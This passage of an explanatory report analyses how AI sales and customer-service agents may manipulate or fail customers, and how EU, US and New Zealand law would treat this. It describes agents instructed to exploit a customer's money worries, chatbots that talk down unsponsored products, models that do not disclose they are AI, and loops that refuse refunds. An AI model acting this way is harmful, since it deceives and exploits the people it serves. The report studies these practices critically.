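Tailoring can also support autonomy. Susser and colleagues think an autonomous person must be able to deliberate and to give rough reasons for her choices that she can endorse as her own. She doesn't have to be free of influence, since nobody is. If Ruth has no savings, an agent that explains how the cover would deal with a bill she couldn't pay is helping her to deliberate and to form such reasons. A ban on mentioning her finances would limit the agent to generic information.

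Adults may also accept a bias they know about. Sunstein argues that people can even consent to manipulation itself, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use any technique that might help him quit. The justification is weaker when the manipulator only infers consent. A customer who opens a chat to ask about her bill has agreed to much less than one who walks into a showroom.

Critics reply that a pushy shop assistant reaches the customers of one shop, while an agent can use the same sales line on millions of people after the company has tested it against hundreds of other lines. The scale doesn't make Ruth's own conversation any worse, but it means that even a small wrong deserves regulators' attention.

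A human assistant would also have forgotten Ruth's remark by April, but the agent kept it until it became useful. Susser and colleagues add that patterns across many users can reveal weaknesses that people can't see in themselves. Ruth could reasonably resent the company for saving something she said in confidence and using it to sell to her, even if this hardly affected her decision.

It is also harder to see what an agent is doing. Susser and colleagues compare digital technology to a pair of glasses, which people look through without noticing. In a shop, a customer might overhear the assistant pushing insurance cover on everyone in the queue, but in a chat they see only their own conversation.

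An agent's appearance of neutrality seems the most serious of these differences, because it undermines the argument from consent. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about advertisements designed to look like news, which people read as information unless they are unusually vigilant. Ruth asked a factual question, and the agent put its sales pitch in the same message and the same tone as the answer. She can't consent to a bias she doesn't know about. Knowing may not be enough either, since people can consent to a bias but badly underestimate it, as the investors who used the bank's chatbot seem to have done.

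The comparison with human sellers is also a weaker argument than its defenders suggest, because a shop manager who told staff to find worried customers and frighten them into buying insurance would be acting badly too.

### What a notice could change

If manipulation is hidden influence, disclosure can end it only by revealing what was hidden. "We earn commission on this cover" doesn't reveal the instruction about money worries. Similarly, the bookshop's labels didn't reveal how the chatbot was treating the other books. A complete notice to Ruth would be something like "We're mentioning this because people who worry about money buy it more often". If she still bought the cover, the company would not have manipulated her by this definition, but she would be just as badly off. So disclosure could improve the company's moral position without helping any customers.

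Sunstein regards openness as necessary in ordinary cases but not sufficient. Ruth needs a notice that gets her to think, and "£108 a year, and you pay the first £75" would do that better than a statement about commission. In the interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, Sunstein suggests that disclosure and social norms may be the right response to algorithms that exploit each person's vulnerability, but he leaves open the possibility that legal intervention may be needed.

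On Klenk's account, a company that adds a notice only because a rule requires it is just as careless as before. Those who start from digital vulnerability think a notice changes little, because the company still decides what the agent offers, when the agent offers it and how to word the notice. That is one reason to ask the company to justify its design instead of asking Ruth to see through it.

### If she is glad she bought it

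Six months later, Ruth drops her phone. With the cover, the repair costs her £75 instead of £240, so after £54 in payments she is £111 better off. Then a newspaper publishes the system prompt. She reads it and says she would buy the cover again. Did the company wrong her?

In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein recommends separating what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified. Ruth's approval bears mainly on how wrongly the company acted. It also has some bearing on whether she was manipulated, because Sunstein thinks manipulation often leaves people with a justified sense of betrayal, and she doesn't feel betrayed.

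Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, gives two grounds for a moral right not to be manipulated. One concerns welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so an outsider who overrides their choice is likely to choose worse. Ruth has little to complain about on this ground because she came out ahead, but her luck doesn't justify the practice. About four in five customers who bought the same cover would have had no repair that year, and the company took the same gamble with their money.

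The other ground is respect for people's capacity to decide for themselves, an idea that goes back to Kant. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, whatever the outcome, so a company can manipulate someone who would have bought the cover anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. Few people feel that way about phone insurance, and Susser and colleagues accept that we may tolerate more influence over what people buy than over how they vote. So any wrong the company did Ruth on this ground was probably small.

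She may also approve of having the cover but object to how the company used what she told it in March. When readers kept their books after the debriefing, this showed only that they wanted the books, not whether they minded being steered towards them. A company that wanted to rely on its customers' approval would have to tell them everything, then ask both whether they wanted the product and whether they minded the steering.

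Approval given afterwards, even if wholehearted, is not consent. A friend who borrows your bicycle without asking may be right that you would have said yes, which makes them easy to forgive, but you still had a right to be asked.

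## How EU law would treat manipulative and tailored selling

EU consumer law has mostly not defined manipulation. Authorities instead assess whether a sales practice is likely to make people take decisions they would not otherwise have taken. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would add explicit bans on manipulative design.

The European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments have yet to decide on the proposed Digital Fairness Act. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (roughly, "Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slacker of a law"; Meineck, 2026), dated December 2, analyses the Commission's draft. Until a new law passes, older laws apply to every chatbot that sells in the EU.

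### The law already in force

The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which the Commission's explanatory memorandum describes as a general safety net. It prohibits misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. A general clause also prohibits any other practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. A practice does this if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides differently, even if she loses no money.

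Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is presumed to be reasonably well informed and observant. In a 2024 case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered insurance alongside loans, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such a person can still have cognitive biases, but held that offering the two products together was not automatically unfair. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect an especially vulnerable group, courts consider an average member of that group instead. The directive names infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability.

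Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threshold for both bans is high, as the system must materially distort someone's behaviour, on purpose or in effect, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

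Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its severity, scale and reversibility all matter. Temporary problems such as heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone may feel it. One example in the guidelines is an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in desperate financial trouble. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation.

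The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, governs what a company may do with a customer's record. It defines profiling as automated analysis of matters such as someone's finances, health, tastes or behaviour. A company needs a legal basis for profiling and generally can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If a customer objects to direct marketing, the company must stop all use of their data for that purpose. Data about sensitive matters, such as health or religion, has stronger protection.

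People also have a right under Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A sales suggestion will rarely count as such a decision, but the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) leave open whether a platform's choice of content for a user can, particularly when the consequences are serious.

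### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The proposal would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation, which would apply directly and replace 27 national versions. It keeps the directive's substance and adds a chapter of specific duties. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), breaking any of these duties would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not also have to prove a lapse in professional diligence.

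Article 10 forbids traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, contains almost the same ban, but that ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. This matters for customer agents because a phone company that sells its own plans on its site is not an online platform.

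A blacklist supplements the general ban. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) reports 62 practices that would be unlawful in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns. They include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also mentions repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and deliberately making it complicated to refuse.

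Several of these examples would fit a chat in which Ruth tries to leave her phone company and the agent keeps asking why. They don't cover an agent that fails to mention that she can switch free of charge, so an authority would have to treat that as a misleading omission.

The Commission could extend the list of dark patterns by delegated act, without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this but want the power to cover the whole blacklist, since unfair selling also happens offline. They also note that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A companion app that pleads with a user to stay could therefore break the rules even if she buys nothing.

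Article 5(3) changes who counts as vulnerable. It refers to disability, age, credulity, or a specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances rather than membership of a category. But the requirement that the circumstance be grave is demanding, and it makes the provision much narrower than the idea of digital vulnerability, which covers every customer.

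Two articles deal with tailoring directly. Article 12 bans adverts based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data. Article 13 bans personalised prices based on profiling only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article obliges traders to process extra personal data to find out whether a consumer belongs to these groups.

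The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. It could do so only for widespread infringements with a Union dimension. Under the current rules on cooperation between consumer authorities, these are infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, which together hold at least two-thirds of the EU's population. An infringement involving a global shopping assistant could meet this test, but one by a phone company that operates in a single country could not. For smaller cross-border cases, national authorities would need the power to impose a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

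The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' reactions, cites a timetable under which the whole law would apply to companies by 2030 at the latest.

### Is a sentence in a chat an interface?

Article 10 probably covers what the agent writes as well as the chat window it writes in, although a company could argue that it covers only the window, since most people take "interface" to mean buttons and menus. The DSA, whose wording Article 10 echoes, defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and a chat agent is software. Article 10 also covers how a trader *operates* the interface, and a system prompt that tells the agent to disparage unsponsored products is a clear example of that.

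The law is harder to apply to a single odd sentence from the model. If the model makes a customer feel guilty once in 10,000 chats, against its instructions, it would be hard to argue that the interface is likely to manipulate. If it does so in one cancellation out of five, the company's good intentions shouldn't be much of a defence, because the test is what the interface is likely to do.

Whether Article 10 covers sentences may make little difference in practice. Under the 2005 directive, anything a trader says, does or leaves out in direct connection with a sale is a commercial practice, whether in a shop, on the phone or in a chat, and the new regulation would keep this definition. If a court held that Article 10 did not cover sentences, the authority would rely on the general rules instead and have somewhat more to prove.

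The wording of Article 10 leaves unclear whether manipulation must affect consumers' economic behaviour to be covered. After deception and manipulation, the article lists interfaces likely to "otherwise materially distort" that behaviour. "Otherwise" suggests that deception and manipulation are themselves kinds of material distortion. On that reading, a company could defend itself by showing that its trick did not change what anyone bought. A court might equally well treat manipulation as a separate ground, and Parliament and the Council could settle the matter by redrafting the sentence.

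### A chatbot that talks down unsponsored products

The bookshop chatbot praised the sponsored novels and gave the others flat descriptions and caveats. A real shop that did this without telling customers would very probably already break the 2005 directive. Hiding the commercial intent of a practice is a misleading omission if it is likely to affect what people buy. The directive's blacklist also bans showing search results without clearly disclosing paid placement, though lawyers could argue about whether a request to a chatbot is a search query.

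The labelled version of the chatbot is a harder case, because readers knew that it would promote some books and saw which ones. The authority could still rely on the rule that accurate information can mislead through its overall presentation. Readers who see five descriptions from one assistant may well assume that it wrote them all to the same standard, and the label didn't correct that assumption. The shop would reply that everyone expects a seller to praise what it is paid to promote. That is a fairly good defence of the glowing paragraph about the sponsored book, but a much weaker defence of the caveats, which looked like candid advice but were added mainly to books without a sponsor.

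Article 10 would suit this version better because the authority could allege manipulation without having to find a misleading statement. A judge would have to accept that steering can be manipulative even when the seller admits having an interest. Those who define manipulation as hidden influence could agree, because the unequal treatment of the books stayed hidden.

Article 5 of the AI Act would almost certainly not apply to a chatbot that steers readers to a different well-liked novel, because they suffer no significant harm. It could apply if a bank used the same technique to move people's pensions into a fund that always paid less, so whether it applies depends heavily on what the chatbot is selling. The 2005 directive does not require significant harm, which makes it more useful against most everyday steering.

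### A chatbot that uses a customer's worry

Suppose Ruth lives in Ireland, and her phone company's agent again has an order in its system prompt to raise customers' money worries. The agent uses her worry about surprise bills to offer her the same insurance, now for €9 a month, without mentioning that she must pay the first €75 of any repair.

The simplest case against the company is that its agent does not mention the €75 until after she has agreed to buy. This is likely to be a misleading omission, because the €75 is a main feature of the product. The company could fix the omission by adding one sentence, but the agent could still use her worry to sell to her.

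An authority that objected to the use of Ruth's worry itself would probably turn to the rules on aggressive selling. One factor under these rules is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the customer's judgment. The system prompt makes it easy to prove the company's knowledge. It would be harder to prove that the circumstance was grave enough, because anxiety about bills is ordinary. The case would be far stronger if Ruth had written that bailiffs were coming on Friday.

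The new Article 5(3) uses this test of gravity, so it would not lower the threshold. But it would let a court judge a pitch aimed at people in serious financial trouble by its likely effect on them. The present text does not obviously cover people who are in debt but not ill, old or credulous.

Article 12 would not protect Ruth, because she is an adult and money worries are not legally sensitive data. If she had told the company that she was being treated for anxiety, that would be health data, and the company could not use it to target adverts at her. Courts would still have to decide whether a sentence in a support chat counts as a targeted advert. This distinction between money worries and health makes sense in data protection, but it has little to do with how easily a seller can exploit what she says.

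Article 13 covers only the price. The ban could apply if the company charged worried customers €11 and everyone else €9, and if Ruth's circumstances were grave enough to make her vulnerable. It doesn't apply if everyone pays €9. The proposal therefore gives her more specific protection against a tailored price than against a tailored argument, although a manipulative argument could cost her €108 a year and the higher price would add only €24.

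The GDPR may be the most practical of these laws in Ruth's case. She mentioned her worry while getting help with a bill, so the company would have to show that using it to sell insurance is compatible with that purpose or has a separate legal basis. She could also object to direct marketing, and the company would then have to stop using her record for it. But she would first have to know that the agent was using her record to sell to her, and she wouldn't learn that from a friendly reference to something she once said.

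The AI Act again fits this case poorly. Financial hardship can count as a specific economic situation, but a general worry probably doesn't, and each customer loses little. An agent that pushed costly loans on people it had identified as deep in debt would be much closer to the guidelines' example.

### Proving distortion when every chat is different

EU law can deal with false statements easily. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a Hungarian cable company had engaged in a misleading practice when it gave a departing customer the wrong date for the end of his billing period, even though the error affected only him. If an agent wrongly told Ruth she couldn't switch yet, the law would treat that the same way, and the company couldn't excuse itself by showing that other customers got the right answer.

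Steering by emphasis is different, because each transcript may look innocent. But an authority only has to show that the practice is likely to change what customers buy, not that a particular customer would have bought something else. It can treat the instruction and the pattern of replies as the practice, rather than any one conversation. The company's own sales tests may be the best evidence, since a firm that chose certain wording because it raised sales by 20% can hardly deny that the wording changes decisions.

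Without such tests, an authority could run its own experiment, comparing people who use the ordinary agent with people who use a neutral one. If the effect were as large as in the bookshop, about 35 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. If the agent raised the share of sponsored choices by only 5 percentage points, the authority would need about 1,300 people in each group. The company would also have to supply the neutral version, because an outsider can't edit its system prompt.

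National authorities can already demand documents and make test purchases under a false identity. They would still have to know what to ask for, because a company can keep instructions outside the system prompt, as WhatsApp did. Meineck considers the ban on manipulative design one of the draft's ambitious parts, but thinks its value will depend on whether authorities can enforce it.

### Criticisms and replies

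Much of the criticism concerns the words "reasonable certainty". Meineck points out that minors and vulnerable people could still get personalised prices whenever the company isn't sure enough that they belong to these groups. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog finds the bans narrower than the headlines suggest because companies have no duty to find out, which means a company could benefit from not checking.

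This drafting is reasonable because a duty to identify every vulnerable customer would require companies to collect the data that critics don't want them to have. The EDPB takes a similar view of age checks and tells platforms to avoid methods that identify users unambiguously.

Chat agents make the threshold harder to apply than the drafters may have expected. A language model can often guess someone's age or money troubles from a few messages, and the models in the flight-booking tests adjusted their advice to such guesses without being told to. If an agent adjusts its offers to a weakness it has inferred and no employee sees the inference, it isn't clear whether the trader counts as knowing about it, and the trader would have a strong incentive to say that it didn't know.

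A second gap is the lack of a general ban on adverts that exploit vulnerability. The Commission's impact assessment included one in its preferred option, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the ban does not appear in Article 12. This is odd, since the explanatory memorandum describes the Commission's mandate as covering online profiling, especially where it exploits vulnerabilities for commercial purposes. Meineck notes that advertisers could still sort people by wealth or by whether they see themselves as losers. He would ban all tracking and profiling for advertising. A gym could then still advertise in a fitness app, because that requires no profile. Such a ban would go much further than the experiments on tailoring alone can justify, but Meineck also objects to the surveillance that profiling requires.

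Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, thinks the draft leaves too much work to users. The main example is Article 17, which covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain interactions with AI, and would mostly require companies to give users a way to turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of what happened with cookie banners, with companies making the controls tiresome and then blaming the law for the annoyance.

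The Commission considered having such features off by default. Its impact assessment rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted these features to be opt-in. That is weak evidence of what the public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action. A stronger argument for turning them off by default is that most readers of the bookshop's labelled chat reported no bias, so a protection that depends on users noticing a problem and finding a switch will probably miss many of them.

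The Commission defends the proposal as a whole by arguing that the 2005 directive predates the data economy and personalisation, and that a review found gaps and legal uncertainty. The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU.

Companies made their main argument, that existing EU law already deals with these harms, before the text of the Digital Fairness Act existed. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others said this in the Commission's consultation. In October, the tech industry association CCIA agreed that vulnerable consumers need special attention, but called for "getting the balance right" (*Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online*, 2026).

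The companies are partly right, since the 2005 directive would probably cover the unlabelled bookshop chatbot and the missing €75 today. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says such design has still spread because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. A blacklist helps with this problem, but it helps less with chat agents, because their most effective methods, such as a lukewarm description, are hard to put on a list.

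### Agents that buy for the customer

The newest part of the proposal deals with software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains that Article 26 would cover both independent agents that buy from many shops and a retailer's own shopping assistant. It would not cover an agent that only answers questions.

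On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria she sets (such as those above a certain price), or none. She could change this at any time. Before she confirms a contract, the agent would have to give her key information, which Dolejš reports would include the price and the seller's identity.

Under Article 26(4)(b), if an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she has told it to buy without asking. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore reorder her coffee automatically, while one that earns commission on the coffee would have to ask first. William Fry's lawyers compare this requirement to a human agent's duty of loyalty. Dolejš reports that the law professor Christoph Busch, whose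 work the impact assessment cites, sees it as a way to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents".

The rule should at least prevent purchases made without the consumer's knowledge, and it gives companies a reason to build agents without commissions. It may do much less to prevent agents from steering consumers' choices. Readers of the labelled bookshop chat also made the final choice themselves, yet the labels left most of the chatbot's influence intact. An agent with a conflict of interest that selects the options and writes the descriptions can influence consumers in the same way, and asking them to confirm the purchase comes too late to undo that influence. Article 26 also excludes financial services, where a biased agent could do some of the worst damage.

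Sellers can influence such an agent without paying its provider. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) is about how sellers' cues, such as a "bestseller" badge or a phrase in a product description, sway agents that buy for customers. As William Fry's lawyers describe it, the duty to disclose applies to the provider's payments and conflicts, so it would not cover a shop that had merely learned which words a popular agent prefers.

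If the badge is false, the shop is misleading consumers in the ordinary way. A true badge that a person would ignore but that reliably sways a model is much harder to assess, because the legal test is the effect on the average consumer, and here the consumer may never see the page. A court could treat the agent's choice as the consumer's, since under the draft's recitals consumers keep their rights when software buys for them. It would then have to decide whether exploiting a quirk of the software distorts the consumer's own behaviour, and what a reasonably observant agent would have noticed.

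## Rules on identifying the machine, reaching a person and answering for what it says

The Digital Fairness Act deals mainly with how companies sell. A customer with an ordinary complaint needs more basic protection. She needs to know whether she is talking to a machine, to reach a person when the machine can't help, and to hold the company to what the machine told her. Different laws cover these needs, and some are narrower than press reports suggest.

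Suppose Ruth asks a large electronics shop's chatbot how long the return period is for a tablet. It tells her 30 days, so she buys the tablet for $200. On day 20 she asks for a refund. The chatbot refuses because the shop's written policy allows only 14 days. Each time she objects, it sends her back to the returns menu.

### Telling customers that it is a machine

| Rule | In force | Whom it binds | When the business must tell customers |
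|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| California's older bot law | July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot online to deceive people into a purchase | No general duty, but disclosure is a defence |
| California's AB 1609 | January 1, 2027 | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue | If a reasonable person is likely to mistake the bot for a human |
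| Utah's AI law | May 2024 | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | When a customer clearly asks |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Businesses that deal with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could mistake the bot for a human |
| New York City's proposal | Not yet | Any company doing business in the city | At the start of the conversation |

Article 50 puts the duty on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A shop that commissions an own-brand assistant built on someone else's model may therefore be the assistant's provider. National authorities enforce the duty, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed some of the Act's other duties, but not this one.

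Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, notes the exception for cases where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. This exception could cover much of customer service, since nearly everyone in the British experiment on chatbot labels recognised the AI without a label. A shop could plausibly rely on the exception for a plain chat window, but hardly for a natural-sounding voice on the phone.

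California's older law is difficult to enforce because it depends on intent. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), it prohibits misleading people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and so encourage a purchase. A company that merely gave its chatbot a first name and a cheerful photo could deny any such purpose. AB 1609 removes the intent requirement. It also requires the notice to be in the same medium as the conversation, so a customer on the phone has to hear it. California has a similar rule for companion chatbots, but Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* points out that it excludes bots used only for customer service.

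Utah mostly requires businesses to disclose their use of AI only when a customer asks, although people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations. The state can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation. A company could break Utah's rule by accident, since models playing a human professional often fail to disclose that they are AI unless their instructions allow it. Maine treats a violation of its own disclosure rule as an unfair trade practice.

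More such laws are likely. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that legislators in 37 US states have introduced over 120 bills on chatbots. The laws that have passed mostly concern disclosure and safety, especially for children, and few if any focus on customer service.

None of these notices would help Ruth get her money back. Customers react very differently to learning that they are talking to a machine, but they can't learn from the notice whose interest the machine serves. Ruth probably guessed that a bot was refusing her, but she can't tell whether it misread the policy or the shop instructed it to turn down every first request.

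### California's 15 minutes

California's AB 1609 does more for customers stuck with a chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2026, and presented it as a common-sense law that would mean "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text of the law. Once Ruth types something like "agent", the shop must make a good-faith effort either to connect her with a person within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. After she gets through, it must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. These duties apply during the shop's regular business hours. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply if she makes her request by email, contact form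 or voicemail.

The law protects customers whose account address is in California, wherever the business is based. It covers only goods and paid services. It exempts credit reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. So Ruth might have this right against the electronics shop but not against her phone company.

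The "good faith" standard also gives businesses considerable leeway. A company meets it by using commercially reasonable methods designed to achieve compliance, so a shop with a sensible staffing plan won't break the law just because a customer waits 25 minutes on a busy Monday. Outages and emergencies are also valid excuses.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so Ruth can't sue under it, and it gives her no compensation. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The smallest company the law covers would pay at most about 0.001% of its annual revenue for a first violation. But the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each neglected customer is a separate violation, a company that neglected 1,000 customers could owe nearly $10 million, which would make the law a serious threat even to a large business.

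The biggest gap is that the person Ruth reaches may have no power to help her. In June, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule or only one qualified to resolve the issue. The final text defines a customer service agent as a person who provides customer service or support, and doesn't require them to have power over refunds. An employee who reads the 14-day policy aloud to Ruth would probably satisfy the law. As the Taobao experiment suggested, better-worded replies may achieve little without the power to give refunds.

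### New York's proposal against "doom loops"

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rule on October 20, 2026, under the city's existing consumer protection law. Sundaram reports that the city administration called it the first of its kind in the country. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, wrote that the city could be the first place in the country to protect consumers from doom loops, which are conversations or phone menus that keep sending a customer round without solving the problem. California had signed its law three weeks earlier, but New York's rule would cover companies of any size and would also regulate the quality of the machine's answers, which California's law doesn't.

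New York City's proposal treats two practices as deceptive. One is failing to tell customers clearly at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative, as Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains. The other is promising customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to menus that don't address their problem, or giving them irrelevant or wrong answers. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, notes that the proposal covers old phone menus as well as AI agents, because its definition depends on whether a person or a machine is talking.

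According to Brinsa, the city would presume that a business is breaking the rule if it offers no way to reach a human, but the business could try to prove otherwise. It could avoid the presumption by providing a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, it could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address and a callback within a stated time. News reports, which are less detailed, suggest a stricter rule that would require businesses to let every customer talk to a person.

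Ruth's case against the shop would depend on the loop back to the returns menu, because a single firm refusal, even a mistaken one, might not count as repeated and unreasonable. If the city proved a violation, the shop would owe Ruth restitution and face a fine of $525, rising to $1,050 for a second violation and $3,500 for each one after that. Restitution makes this rule more useful to a customer than California's, although its fines are lower.

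The proposal would also make companies measure how often their systems fail. Many judge a chatbot by the share of conversations that never reach an employee, which the industry calls containment or deflection. By that measure, Ruth's chat would count as a success if she gave up. Companies would have to compile figures at least once a year on how many automated conversations solved the problem without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The 72-hour figure would include Ruth's case if she tried again the next day, but not if she never tried again.

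The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19. Samuel Levine, its consumer commissioner, said the start date would depend on how many comments the city received, and that companies would then have a transition period.

### The EU right covers financial services, not ordinary shopping

A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance entitles consumers to ask for human intervention when a trader uses online tools such as chatbots. Member states had to apply it from June 19, 2026. In July 2026, Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* reported more broadly that Irish shoppers would soon have a right to speak to someone over the phone. The Department of Finance was implementing the rules, which also suggests that they cover only financial services.

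Someone opening a savings account online can ask to deal with a person before signing. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases", and the directive doesn't require the person to be available by phone. According to Inside Privacy, the EU's consumer credit law also provides for human intervention, but consumers have no such right across all sectors. The Commission's review of consumer law identified this gap. The Digital Fairness Act would be an obvious place to fill it, and Parliament and the Council can still change the draft.

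Ruth's tablet isn't a financial service, so she would have to rely on a more general duty. EU law requires online traders to give customers a way to contact them quickly and communicate efficiently. A German consumer association objected that Amazon didn't display a phone number. According to Unless' *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, the Court of Justice held in 2019 that Amazon didn't have to provide one in every case if other channels, such as online chat or a callback, were quick, efficient and easy to find.

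The EU has since changed the wording that judgment relied on. The directive used to require a phone number only "where available", but since May 2022 online traders have had to give both a phone number and an email address. They must still let consumers contact them quickly and efficiently.

It is less clear whether a chatbot can meet that requirement. Inside Privacy argues that chatbots can't replace human contact. Unless, which sells customer agents to companies, argues that a good chatbot can meet the requirement, but that one with no way to bypass it is a risk. The judgment doesn't settle this, because the Court referred to online chat but didn't consider AI. Ruth could reasonably argue that a bot that keeps returning her to the same menu isn't efficient communication. The shop would answer that she could have sent an email, but that is a good answer only if someone at the shop reads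 the emails it receives.

She would get little help from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, because losing $200 on a tablet would rarely be significant enough for them to apply.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

Reaching a person won't help Ruth if the shop can deny responsibility for what its chatbot told her. Courts and regulators have mostly refused to let businesses do this. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued in February 2024.

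Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the company was responsible for everything on it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

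Ruth's case is very similar. The chatbot made a promise that contradicted the written policy, and she relied on it when she bought the tablet. She would still have to prove what the chatbot said, as Moffatt did with a screenshot. If she would have bought the tablet anyway, her claim would be weaker, because the false answer wouldn't have caused her loss. The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. Its influence comes from its reasoning, which is hard to dispute, since a shop could hardly deny responsibility for writing "30 days" on a poster.

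New Zealand's consumer and competition regulator, the Commerce Commission, reached the same conclusion in guidance of November 18, 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) gives an example almost identical to Ruth's situation, in which a chatbot promises a refund policy the business doesn't offer. The guidance creates no new law. Under the Fair Trading Act 1986, which bans misleading conduct, the business can be responsible even if it bought the chatbot from another company. The maximum penalty for a business is NZ$600,000, and each breach may be penalised separately. This gives companies a much stronger reason to check their chatbots than one customer's claim for the price of a tablet.

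The Commission recommends testing customer-facing tools regularly and keeping records that support what the business tells consumers. It also warns against personalised prompts that pressure people into decisions they might not otherwise make. This warning comes closer to addressing steering than most rules on chatbot accuracy do.

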